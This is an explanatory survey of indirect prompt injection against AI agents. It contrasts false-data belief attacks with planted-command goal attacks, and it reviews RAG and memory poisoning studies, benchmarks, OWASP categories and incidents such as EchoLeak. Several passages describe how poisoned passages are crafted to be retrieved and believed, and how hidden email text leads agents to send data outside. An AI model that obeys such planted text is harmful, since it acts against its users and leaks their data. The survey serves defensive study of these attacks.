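# Retrieved text as a way to change an AI agent's goals rather than its beliefs

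## What does an AI agent read, and who can write to it?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. The tools may search the web, open files, send email or move money. The model's context is all the text available to it when it chooses its next step. The user and the developer write some of this text. Much of the rest is retrieved content, which comes from outside the user's request and includes search results, documents, tool output and stored memories. Strangers write much of this content, but the agent still has to act on it because an assistant that ignored every email and web page would be of little use.

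An attacker who controls a page or message that the agent will read can give it a false fact, so that it does the user's task wrongly (a belief attack), or can try to give it a different task (a goal attack). Whether a defence against one also stops the other depends on how text reaches the model.

### One task, step by step

For example, a user might ask a banking agent to pay the December bill, which is in a text file. The context starts with the system prompt, in which the developer describes the agent's job, its rules and the tools it may call. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, adds the user's request and sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs a request to open the file. It cannot do this itself, so the harness opens the file, appends the contents to the context and queries the model again. The context now includes a payee, an amount and an account number,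 all written by the biller. The model outputs a request for a payment with those details. The harness makes the payment, appends the bank's confirmation and queries the model a third time, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new query to the model repeats everything that came before it. A page that the agent opened at step three is therefore still in the model's input at step ninety, unless the harness has replaced the history with a shorter version to save space.

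Over a long task the context fills up with text from quite different writers:

| Text in the context | Who writes it | Can a stranger change it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | No |
| The request | The user | No |
| Earlier tool calls and reasoning | The model | Only by influencing the model |
| Sender names, file names, message numbers | The tool or the service behind it | Not directly |
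| Bodies of emails, web pages, files, comments | Whoever posted or sent them | Yes |
| Passages from a document store | Whoever contributed to the store | Often |
| Long-term memories | The agent, in earlier sessions | Indirectly |

A single tool result can fall under several of these rows. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that fetches email. The mail service fills in the sender's address and the message number, while the person who sent the message chooses the subject and the body. All four arrive in one block of text. To check whether a message came from the user's boss, an agent has to look at the sender field, which is only a few characters away from text the attacker wrote.

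An agent often needs text written by strangers to do its task. To pay a bill, for example, it has to read the account number from the bill. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences and found that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full. Defences that block outside text therefore look better on these benchmarks than they would on tasks that depend on that text.

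### Document stores and memories

In the banking example the model asked for a file by name. Many systems also search a store of documents for passages that might help, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it with a copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network, the text encoder, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers placed so that texts on similar matters lie close together. A question encoder does the same for the question. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text T for a question Q is

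S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the two encoders and Sim measures how close two vectors lie, for instance by their inner product. The system takes the k texts with the highest scores and passes them to the model along with the question. Lewis and colleagues used a k of 5 or 10 in training, and simply joined each retrieved text to the question.

The formula has no term for truth or authorship. If three passages score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.40 and k is 2, the top two go into the context, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that the system's information can be updated by replacing the store, but anyone who can add a page to the store can also change that information. According to Zou and colleagues, an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, or running a website that the store's owner collects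 from, and an employee could do it to a company's private store. They cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Wang and colleagues label such stores "partially trusted" but report that most research treats them as trusted.

Memory works in a similar way, except that the agent fills the store itself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which the agent saves in one session and fetches in another. Long-term memory may hold facts (the user prefers aisle seats), records of the agent's past actions and their results, or step-by-step procedures that the agent follows when a similar task comes up. An agent can write such entries while it is working through web pages and emails, so a stranger's text can end up among them. When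 a later session fetches an entry, current systems have no robust way to check where it came from, and the agent treats it as something it already knows. An attack through a web page works only while the page is in the context, but a single successful write to memory can affect later sessions.

### Why the model cannot simply tell commands from data

The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, the numbered word fragments that language models process. The harness adds role tags that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, so a model may follow a user's instructions but should treat a tool's output only as information. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a tool's output, but does not rule it out.

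SQL databases once had a similar weakness. A visitor could type part of a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the input can never run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models permit no such fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this weakness completely, and recommends limiting what an agent can do if it follows a planted instruction.

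In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models use role tags. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise which tag surrounds a piece of text. They used identical text under every tag so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In an ordinary conversation about gardening with the correct tags, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's. The tags therefore hardly affected the model's internal representation of who was speaking, which followed the style of the text. An attacker can't write the tags but fully controls the style. These figures come from one conversation and one small open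 model, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others.

### What the attacker can and cannot touch

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly meant a user typing something to get around a chatbot's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) recognized that the attacker need not be the person typing, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that arrive through content the model retrieves. The newer term now covers placing text in any outside content so that an agent that reads it acts against its user's intent. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two forms by who the attacker is, which is the user in the direct form and whoever supplies the third-party material in the indirect form.

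Greshake and colleagues also describe how an attacker can get text to an agent. The attacker can put it on a web page or in a social media post and wait for a search to bring it up, perhaps after improving the page's search ranking. For agents that write software, the attacker can put the text in a code repository. Email is a more active method, because the attacker picks the victim and the agent receives the message without requesting it. The text can also be hidden from people. When Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser, it followed instructions that the user could not see.

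Later studies mostly share one threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker can write a web page, email, comment or shared document that the agent may later read, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request or the model. Choi and colleagues also assume that the tools and the services behind them are trustworthy, so a mail service reports the true sender even when that sender is malicious. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no direct access to the agent's memory.

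Studies differ more on what the attacker knows. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the model, whereas Choi and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. Small details can affect whether an attack works. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time when it addressed both the user and the model by name, and 45.8% when it named neither. Getting either name wrong cut the success rate to about 23%.

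### How researchers keep score

That experiment ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark that much of the later work uses or extends. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's aims, such as sending a security code from the user's mailbox to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 pairs, and the four settings together had 629. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 pairs, and all the additional ones are in the workspace.

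In each run, the attack text appears where a stranger's words naturally would. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that it is placed inside realistic email bodies and files, whereas a cruder test would append it to a tool's output. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a second language model as judge because an effective attack might also work on the judge.

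Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent gets right, and researchers measure it both with and without an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, for example by paying the bill and also sending money to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not count such a run as a solved task, while *SecOPD* lets it count towards both scores, so figures for utility under attack are not always comparable across papers.

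If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks when nobody interferes, and the attacker succeeds in 30 of 200 attacked runs, utility is 80% and the attack success rate is 15%. Filters that scan text before the agent reads it need two more measures. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. A filter that flags 90 of 100 poisoned documents and 5 of 100 clean ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. At that false positive rate, an agent that reads ten clean documents per task and halts at the first alarm will halt needlessly in about 40% of its tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the errors are independent).

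Real filters run into this problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter named PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong recent model. Without a filter, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but also reduced utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. When AutoDojo's own generator wrote the attack text, the attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

Attack success rates mean little without a description of the attack. Recent models do very well against the standard attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recorded no successes on either of two current models, though it tested only 20 banking pairs. Attackers who adapt or retry do better. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in which attacks written for that model raised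 the success rate from 11% to 81%. On a separate set of five injection tasks, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the success rate from 57% to 80%.

Newer models resist these attacks better but are still vulnerable. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to get 13 frontier models to do harm and hide it from the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least. Vulnerability also depends on the situation. Scale AI's *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* found that most of the leading commercial models were nearly immune to standard attacks when the user's request was complete, but became vulnerable when a missing detail forced the agent to ask for clarification.

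AgentDojo's injection tasks are all instructions to the agent, so its standard scores measure how agents handle attacks on their goals. Choi and colleagues had to extend the benchmark to test attacks that leave the user's task alone and tamper with the data.

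## What is the difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its goals?

An attack that tampers with an agent's data and an attack that plants a new task can end in the same tool call. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a way to tell them apart. It describes a rational agent by how likely it thinks each state of the world is and by how much it values each action in each state. The agent multiplies the two, adds up the results over all states, and takes the action with the highest total, called its expected utility:

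EU(a) = Σ_s P(s | c) · U(a, s)

Here, a is an action, s is a state of the world, and c is the context. P(s | c) is the probability the agent gives to s after reading c, and U(a, s) is the value of doing a if s is the true state. A belief attack changes only P, while a goal attack changes U.

U can also include rules. If a purchasing agent may not spend more than $10,000 without a manager's approval, U is very low for an unapproved purchase above that amount. An attacker can get past the rule with a false report that the manager approved, which changes P, or with a command that makes the agent disregard the rule, which changes U.

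### The supplier example

An agent that buys parts for a company might value a reliable supplier at 100 and an unreliable one at −50. On the evidence so far, supplier A is reliable with probability 0.9 and supplier B with probability 0.6. An attacker who wants B to get the order can plant a false recall notice about A's parts, which lowers the agent's probability that A is reliable to 0.3. Or the attacker can inject a preference that adds 60 points to B's value, whether or not B is reliable.

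| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | The agent buys from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−50) = 85 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40 | A |
| False recall notice | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) = −5 | 40 | B |
| Injected preference | 85 | 40 + 60 = 100 | B |

If an official register shows that A never recalled anything, and the deceived agent believes it, A's value goes back to 85 and that agent buys from A again. The register makes no difference to the agent with the injected preference, because that agent already rated A as the more reliable supplier and still scores B at 100.

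A belief attack can change an agent's plans as well as its choices. After the recall notice, the agent may decide to cancel its open orders with A and look for replacements, which adds new goals to its plan. These are instrumental goals, which an agent adopts only because they serve something else it values. The agent drops them once it learns there was no recall. A new goal in an agent's plan is therefore weak evidence that its U has changed.

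*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) presents a nearly pure attack on beliefs. The attacker gets ordinary false sentences into an agent's long-term memory, for example that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when they have 20. The sentences contain no command, and the attacker's only aim is to have the agent act on false information in a later session. Only part of the agent's loss of accuracy came from adopting the planted answers. Planted text can also crowd true memories out of the few the agent retrieves, so that its beliefs (P) become inaccurate for lack of evidence, even if it never accepts the false information.

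### Why one purchase does not identify the attack

An investigator who knows only that the agent bought from B can't tell whether an attack changed its beliefs, its goals, or both. If p is the probability that A is reliable, A is worth 150p − 50 and B is worth 40, so the agent prefers B whenever p falls below 0.6. If p stays at 0.9, the agent also prefers B whenever an injected preference for B is worth more than 45. Two weaker attacks can combine to produce the same purchase. Lowering p to 0.75 reduces A's value to 62.5, and a preference worth 25 raises B's to 65.

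Watching more purchases may not show whether an agent's beliefs or its goals have changed. An agent that never saw the recall notice could still give A a 0.9 probability of being reliable but have unusual values. It values every outcome, including that of an order from B, at a third of the usual amount if A is reliable and seven times the usual amount if A is unreliable. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives weights of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which are the deceived agent's probabilities. Every option therefore has the same expected utility for both agents, and they always make the same choices. They also respond to the register in the same way, because new evidence multiplies both agents' weights by the same factors.

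Nobody would describe a purchasing agent that way, but only because of a judgement about which values are plausible, and we cannot derive that judgement from the agent's choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that behaviour alone doesn't determine what an agent wants. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which covers what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's mistakes and biases. Many such pairs fit even a complete record of what the agent would do in every situation. For example, the same behaviour could come from sensible wants and a fairly competent planner, or from the opposite wants and a planner that works against them just as reliably. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairs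 are about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore has to assume something about what the agent wants or how it errs.

An investigator can usually make a reasonable assumption about an AI agent's goal because the user wrote the task down. The investigator can also read the context and look for the planted text. That settles many cases but not all, since the same words can work in several ways. A line in a directory that lists B as the "preferred supplier" might be a claim about B's quality or a report of company policy, and a model might also treat it as an instruction.

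### What a false claim can and cannot bring about

If an attacker changes only an agent's beliefs, the agent still acts on its own utility function U. The attacker can therefore make it take only actions that are best under U given some belief the agent could hold.

The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this kind of influence with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty. An incriminating result therefore puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, and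 the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do better than that, because the judge knows how the investigation works, and the judge's probabilities after the result must average out to the original 0.3. A liar whom the agent trusts isn't bound by this restriction and may push a probability as high as that trust allows. The constraint that carries over to attacks on agents is that the judge always chooses the verdict that the judge thinks best, whatever the judge ends up believing.

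Suppose the purchasing agent is certain that exactly one of A and B is reliable, and add a supplier C whose mediocre parts are worth 20 in either case. If p is the probability the agent assigns to A being reliable, A is worth 150p − 50 and B is worth 100 − 150p. Both are worth 25 at p = 0.5, and one of them is worth more than 25 at any other p, so C is never the best choice. No lie about which of the two is reliable will get the agent to buy from C, even though C is worth more than whichever one is unreliable. A goal attack can get the agent to buy from C at any p by injecting a large enough preference for C.

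This limit depends on the list of states the agent considers, and a new claim can add to it. The attacker can report that A and B both stopped deliveries this morning, a possibility the designer didn't allow for. If the agent believes the report, A and B are each worth −50, and C is the best choice.

Language models can take in claims about almost anything, so an attacker can look for a story under which the harmful action would be right. For example, moving a company's whole balance to an unknown account is a good idea if thieves are emptying the old account and the bank has just opened a safe one, which is a story telephone fraudsters use on people. The limit holds best where U rules out an action in every state the agent could come to believe in. If an agent gives emailing a password a very low value whatever the circumstances, a false story alone will not make it send the password, but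 if the rule has an exception for emergencies, the attacker has a reason to invent one.

### When the agent is unsure what its user wants

So far U has been something the agent simply has. Real assistants have to work out what their users want from a short request and whatever else they can find, such as old emails and saved preferences. The formula needs a second unknown:

EU(a) = Σ_s Σ_θ P(s, θ | c) · U(a, s, θ)

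The letter θ (theta) stands for one possible set of wishes, and U(a, s, θ) is how good action a would be in state s for a user with those wishes. The agent now has beliefs about the world and about its user, and both depend on the text in its context.

Suppose B is worth 40 points, plus another 60 if the company has its own reasons to favour it, and the agent puts the probability of this at q. B's expected value is then 40 + 60q, which exceeds A's 85 when q is above 0.75. If q starts at 0.05, B is worth 43 and the agent orders from A. The attacker then plants a false note saying that the user prefers B. If this raises q to 0.9, B is worth 94 and the agent orders from B.

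Formally this is a belief attack. The note changed P, and U is the same function as before. But the agent now pursues something different, which becomes visible if one averages over the user's possible wishes:

V(a, s) = Σ_θ P(θ | s, c) · U(a, s, θ)

V is the working objective, the value that the agent in practice assigns to each action in each state. Its bonus for B has risen from 3 points to 54. Someone who saw only the agent's purchases could not tell this change from an injected preference worth 54 points.

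An attacker can therefore change what an agent is trying to achieve either directly, by changing U, or indirectly, by changing the agent's beliefs about its user. The two changes need different fixes. A user can correct the false note by telling the agent "I have no preference for B", but that message gives an agent whose own U favours B no reason to change its choice. The problem gets worse if the agent saves the note to long-term memory.

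Much instruction injection may work through beliefs about the user too. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role tags suggest that models often judge who is speaking by the style of the text. A model that mistakes a line on a web page for its user's words has, in effect, a false belief about what the user asked for, but it could still have the general aim of doing what the user wants. If so, a reliable way to tell who wrote what would correct both its beliefs and its working objective. If the model follows commands no matter who wrote them, knowing who wrote them would not be enough.

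### Do language models have beliefs and utilities at all?

One could reasonably object that this distinction describes an idealised buyer and has little to do with the software. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, and it contains no table of probabilities for suppliers or list of values. Its choices can also change when somebody rewords a question, and then no single P and U will reproduce all of them.

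Choi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining attacks through the model's outputs. They write I for the instructions, D_T for trusted data, D_U for data that strangers can write, and D_A for the attacker's text. Instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U)),

where D_U ‖ D_A means that the attacker's text sits inside the untrusted data. In words, the model responds almost as it would if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. They define forged records in the same way, except that the attacker's text works as part of the trusted data. Neither definition mentions a belief or a goal, and one can test both by comparing outputs.

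However, these definitions leave out plain lies. The agent can recognize the false recall notice as a stranger's statement on a web page, not an instruction or a trusted record, and still believe it. Explaining why that is an attack requires something like P.

Another challenge is an attack that seems to change neither beliefs nor goals. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) used a language model to rewrite retrieved documents in a hesitant or overconfident tone while keeping the names, dates and places. A biography of the film director Scott Derrickson gives the same birth date in every version, but the hesitant one adds that the primary documentation is fragmentary. That version made the agent use 109% more tokens. Across the experiments, hesitant text multiplied the number of reasoning steps by up to 4.4, and overconfident text made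 agents answer too early and get it wrong. Zhou and Wang conclude that facts, goals and reasoning style are separate targets, though they call the table that sorts attacks this way conceptual.

Beliefs and goals are harder to separate than their table suggests. "The documentation is fragmentary" is a claim about the evidence, and if it is false, an agent that keeps checking the date is partly the victim of a belief attack. Tone may also affect how well the agent chooses actions based on its beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann would count as a change to the planner. The expected utility formula can't represent such a change because it assumes that the agent always finds the best action.

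The formula works better as a standard of comparison than as a description of what happens inside the model. It predicts that an agent with a false belief and an agent with a foreign goal will respond differently to certain changes, and researchers can test this without examining the model's internals.

### Three working tests

The most direct test is to correct the fact. The investigator restores the context from before the purchase, leaves the planted text in place, adds a true statement from a source the agent trusts, and runs the agent again. Deleting the planted text wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of attack, since it can undo either. The correction must state only the fact, because a message telling the agent to disregard the notice is itself an instruction and might also cancel a planted command.

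A failed correction is weak evidence on its own that the agent's goals have changed. If the register raises the agent's estimate of A's reliability only from 0.3 to 0.5, A is worth 25 and the agent still buys from B, only because of a false belief. Asking the agent for this estimate helps, as does repeating the run, since a model's output can vary between runs.

Another test is to keep the context but change the task, asking the agent which supplier most needs an inspection. The deceived agent should pick A, whose reliability it rates at 0.3 against 0.6 for B. The agent with the injected preference still rates A at 0.9, so it should pick B. A false belief affects every task in which that belief matters and no others. If the agent also steers business to B in tasks where A's reliability doesn't matter, a belief about A's reliability cannot explain it.

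The remaining test, which needs only a record of the run, is whether the user would endorse what the agent did if the planted claim were true. If there had really been a recall, the company would have wanted the order to go to B. A bare command to buy from B makes no claim, so there is nothing to suppose true. Attackers can also use a claim as a pretext for a command. For example, an attacker might claim in a planted message that A has changed its bank and ask for the company's customer list. Even if A had changed its bank, the company would not want the agent to send the list, so the false claim does not explain the act, which suggests a goal attack.

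| Planted text | Choice after the true facts about A | Supplier picked for inspection | Would the user approve if it were true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False recall notice about A | A | A | Yes |
| Command to favour B | B | B | It makes no claim |
| False note that the user prefers B | B, until the user denies the note | B | Yes |

The entries are predictions for an agent that behaves roughly as the formula describes. They also assume that the agent's values don't change when the facts do, so they don't apply to the buyer whose values depended on A's reliability. A real model may give mixed results, such as returning to A in half of the runs after a correction. In that case, the planted text may have affected both its beliefs and its working objective, or the model may be inconsistent.

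### How OWASP divides the same ground

Security practitioners often work from lists published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, has separate entries for Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06) (OWASP, 2025). OWASP defines the difference between these entries in another way than the division between goals and beliefs that their names suggest.

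Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a commentary by a member of the list's review board, quotes the definitions of goal hijack (ASI01) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06). ASI01 covers manipulation of an agent's "objectives, task selection, or decision pathways" by means that include deceptive tool outputs and poisoned external data. ASI06 covers attackers putting "malicious or misleading data" into the information an agent stores and retrieves, which corrupts its later reasoning, planning or tool use. OWASP thus defines goal hijack by what the attack changes, and memory and context poisoning mostly by where the attacker's text is. A false recall notice in the agent's memory belongs under ASI06, but if the agent reads the same notice once on a web page, it could arguably go under ASI01 as poisoned external data that alters a decision. A stored command to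 favour B fits both entries.

The incidents that OWASP's contributors cite show the same overlap. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) classes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, as goal hijack, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as memory poisoning. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides, describes a variant of EchoLeak that is plainly a goal attack, in which hidden text in an email makes the agent respond to a request to summarise a thread by sending earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. In the Gemini case, according to the slides, the planted text altered both facts and instructions that the model retrieved in later tasks, so it was both a belief attack and a goal attack. One slide lists the goal hijack category, ASI01, as "Agent Behavior Hijack", which is closer to what an investigator can observe.

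The persistence of the planted text matters most for ASI06. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, illustrates this with a weakness that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. After a user cloned a code repository and approved the installation of the packages it needed, the attacker's text spread to the agent's persistent memory and then to its system prompt. Anthropic fixed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt. Although the attack planted instructions, the post counts it as a clear case of memory and context poisoning because those instructions kept working across sessions, projects and reboots.

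An older classification comes closer to the formal distinction. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and countermeasures, has separate entries for memory poisoning and for "intent breaking and goal manipulation". Most of its memory scenarios involve false beliefs. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists charter flights as free. In another, the attacker fills a customer service system's shared memory with wrong refund policies. These are false claims about what the company wants, so they also change the system's working objective. In one goal scenario, an attacker gradually adds sub-goals to the agent's plan, and in another, tool output contains hidden instructions. The goal entry also covers an attack that traps the agent in endless self-analysis, which, like Zhou and Wang's hesitant documents, interferes with the agent's reasoning without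 necessarily changing any goal.

The guide leaves false statements in document stores mostly to OWASP's separate list for language model applications. The same false sentence about supplier A can therefore fall under different headings depending on whether the agent fetched it from a document store or from its own memory. The recommended countermeasures differ too. For goal manipulation, the guide suggests having another model check the agent for significant departures from its goal. That check would find no departure after a false recall notice, because the purchasing agent would still be looking for the most reliable supplier, as its user asked.

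## How does retrieved text change what an agent believes, and how does it change what it pursues?

A false recall notice can mislead the purchasing agent only if the agent finds it and then believes it. Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG, the attack that later studies of planted documents take as their starting point, around these two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the system picks the planted text when somebody asks the question the attacker has in mind. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer once the text is in its context. For a single planted text, the chance of success is a product:

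P(success) = P(retrieved) · P(adopted | retrieved)

Each text in PoisonedRAG has one part for each condition. An attacker who can't inspect the retriever can put the question at the front, because a text that contains the question tends to lie close to it in the encoder's space. The rest is a passage that a language model wrote to support the wrong answer. With five such texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

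If the system passes five texts to the model, an attacker who plants five can fill every place, leaving the model with no honest text on the question.

### Attacks with a single document

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add only one document per question. Legitimate passages may appear alongside the planted one and contradict it, so the attack depends more on the planted passage's wording.

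The attacker presents the false answer as news, using a language model to draft a passage that first gives the accepted answer, then describes invented events that overturned it, and finally names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and the correct answer is Greg Wise. The planted passage admits that older cast lists credit Wise, but claims that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error and that film archives now credit Hugh Grant. Before planting the passage, the attacker tests it on a stand-in model. If that model doesn't repeat the false answer, the attacker has the passage rewritten, up to twice by default.

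Lu and colleagues compared this method with PoisonedRAG, which they also limited to one document per question. They tested both on 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, using four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The system passed the five best-matching passages to the model.

| Question set | Attack success, PoisonedRAG | Attack success, ToxicRAG | Planted text ranked first, PoisonedRAG | Planted text ranked first, ToxicRAG |
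|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30–46% | 86–91% | 90% | 47% |
| HotpotQA | 22–46% | 74–80% | 100% | 71% |
| MS MARCO | 34–43% | 61–63% | 79% | 61% |

PoisonedRAG's documents were retrieved more often than ToxicRAG's, but models adopted their claims less often. On MS MARCO, a planted PoisonedRAG document reached the top five results for 88% of questions, yet the attack succeeded for at most 43%, so the models adopted the claim in about half of the cases where one was retrieved, or fewer. A ToxicRAG document reached the top five for only 66% of questions, but the attack succeeded for 61% to 63%, which is more than nine in ten of the cases where one was retrieved. These shares are approximate because the retrieval figures also count documents planted for other questions.

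The high success rates are partly due to the small collections. For Natural Questions, the system searched fewer than 130 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so it was almost certain to retrieve some planted text. MS MARCO had 9,139 genuine passages and gave the lowest success rates. The results also vary between runs. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main comparison and 71% in a later run with nominally the same settings. The lower figure is still far above PoisonedRAG's with one document, but the differences of a few points between ToxicRAG and its closest rivals may be noise.

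### When a false claim changes what an agent does

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested whether planted claims change an agent's actions as well as its answers. They used agents that look for security holes. These agents search for public write-ups of how people broke into similar systems, and base their next steps on what they find. Park and colleagues wrote false write-ups, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and tested them on 11 hacking challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They counted a write-up as adopted only if the agent's strategy depended on a claim that appeared nowhere else.

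The write-ups contained false claims but no commands. They led some agents to give up on a real security hole by making it look impossible to exploit in practice. They led others to go after a hole that didn't exist, or to attack the right one with a method that could not work. All of them were still trying to do what their user had asked. If the claims had been true, the user would have wanted the new plan, so these were belief attacks even though the agents' subgoals changed.

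Whether the agent adopted a false claim depended mainly on what evidence it had to check the claim against. In one challenge, the full system retrieved the false write-up, but the agent also read the program's source code, which contradicted the claim, and rejected it. In another, the false claim was about how a system library interprets an unusual form of network address. Nothing in the challenge files confirmed or contradicted the claim, and the agent believed it. The agent could have run a test, but none of the agents in the study tried to check this sort of claim by experiment.

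Some claims fall between these extremes, in that the files don't settle them but a well-informed model can recognise them as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some of these claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Park and colleagues found the same pattern with real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, but adopted seven of eight false claims about vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data ended. The exception was a claim about a flaw in the Redis database, which an earlier model had believed but Opus 4.6 rejected, citing details of how Redis isolates scripts.

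Competing documents also weakened the effect. When the false write-up was the only source on a point that the agent couldn't check, every model adopted it, but adoption fell as correct write-ups appeared alongside it in the search results. Telling the agent in its prompt to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't also helped. This reduced adoption from 100% to about zero on five challenges, though the agents there had source code to rely on.

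Park and colleagues explain all this by classifying claims according to the evidence available against them. But they assigned real vulnerabilities to levels partly by looking at which claims the model had adopted, so the finding that agents always adopt claims at the highest level is partly a result of how the levels were assigned. The contrast between famous and recent vulnerabilities is better evidence, though it is based on only eleven cases, because nobody could choose the disclosure dates after seeing the results.

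### When does a document outweigh training?

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved claim contradicts what a model learned in training. Bayes' rule describes how a rational reader would weigh the two:

odds(claim | text) = odds(claim) × P(text | claim is true) / P(text | claim is false)

Suppose a model considers a passage of this sort 20 times as likely to exist if its claim is true as if it is false. If training has left the model 99% sure that the claim is false, reading the passage raises the odds that it is true from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, so the model keeps its old answer. If the model starts with no opinion, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%. So the same kind of document misleads a model about last week's vulnerability but not about Log4Shell. The Redis case fits too, because additional training had changed the model's starting odds.

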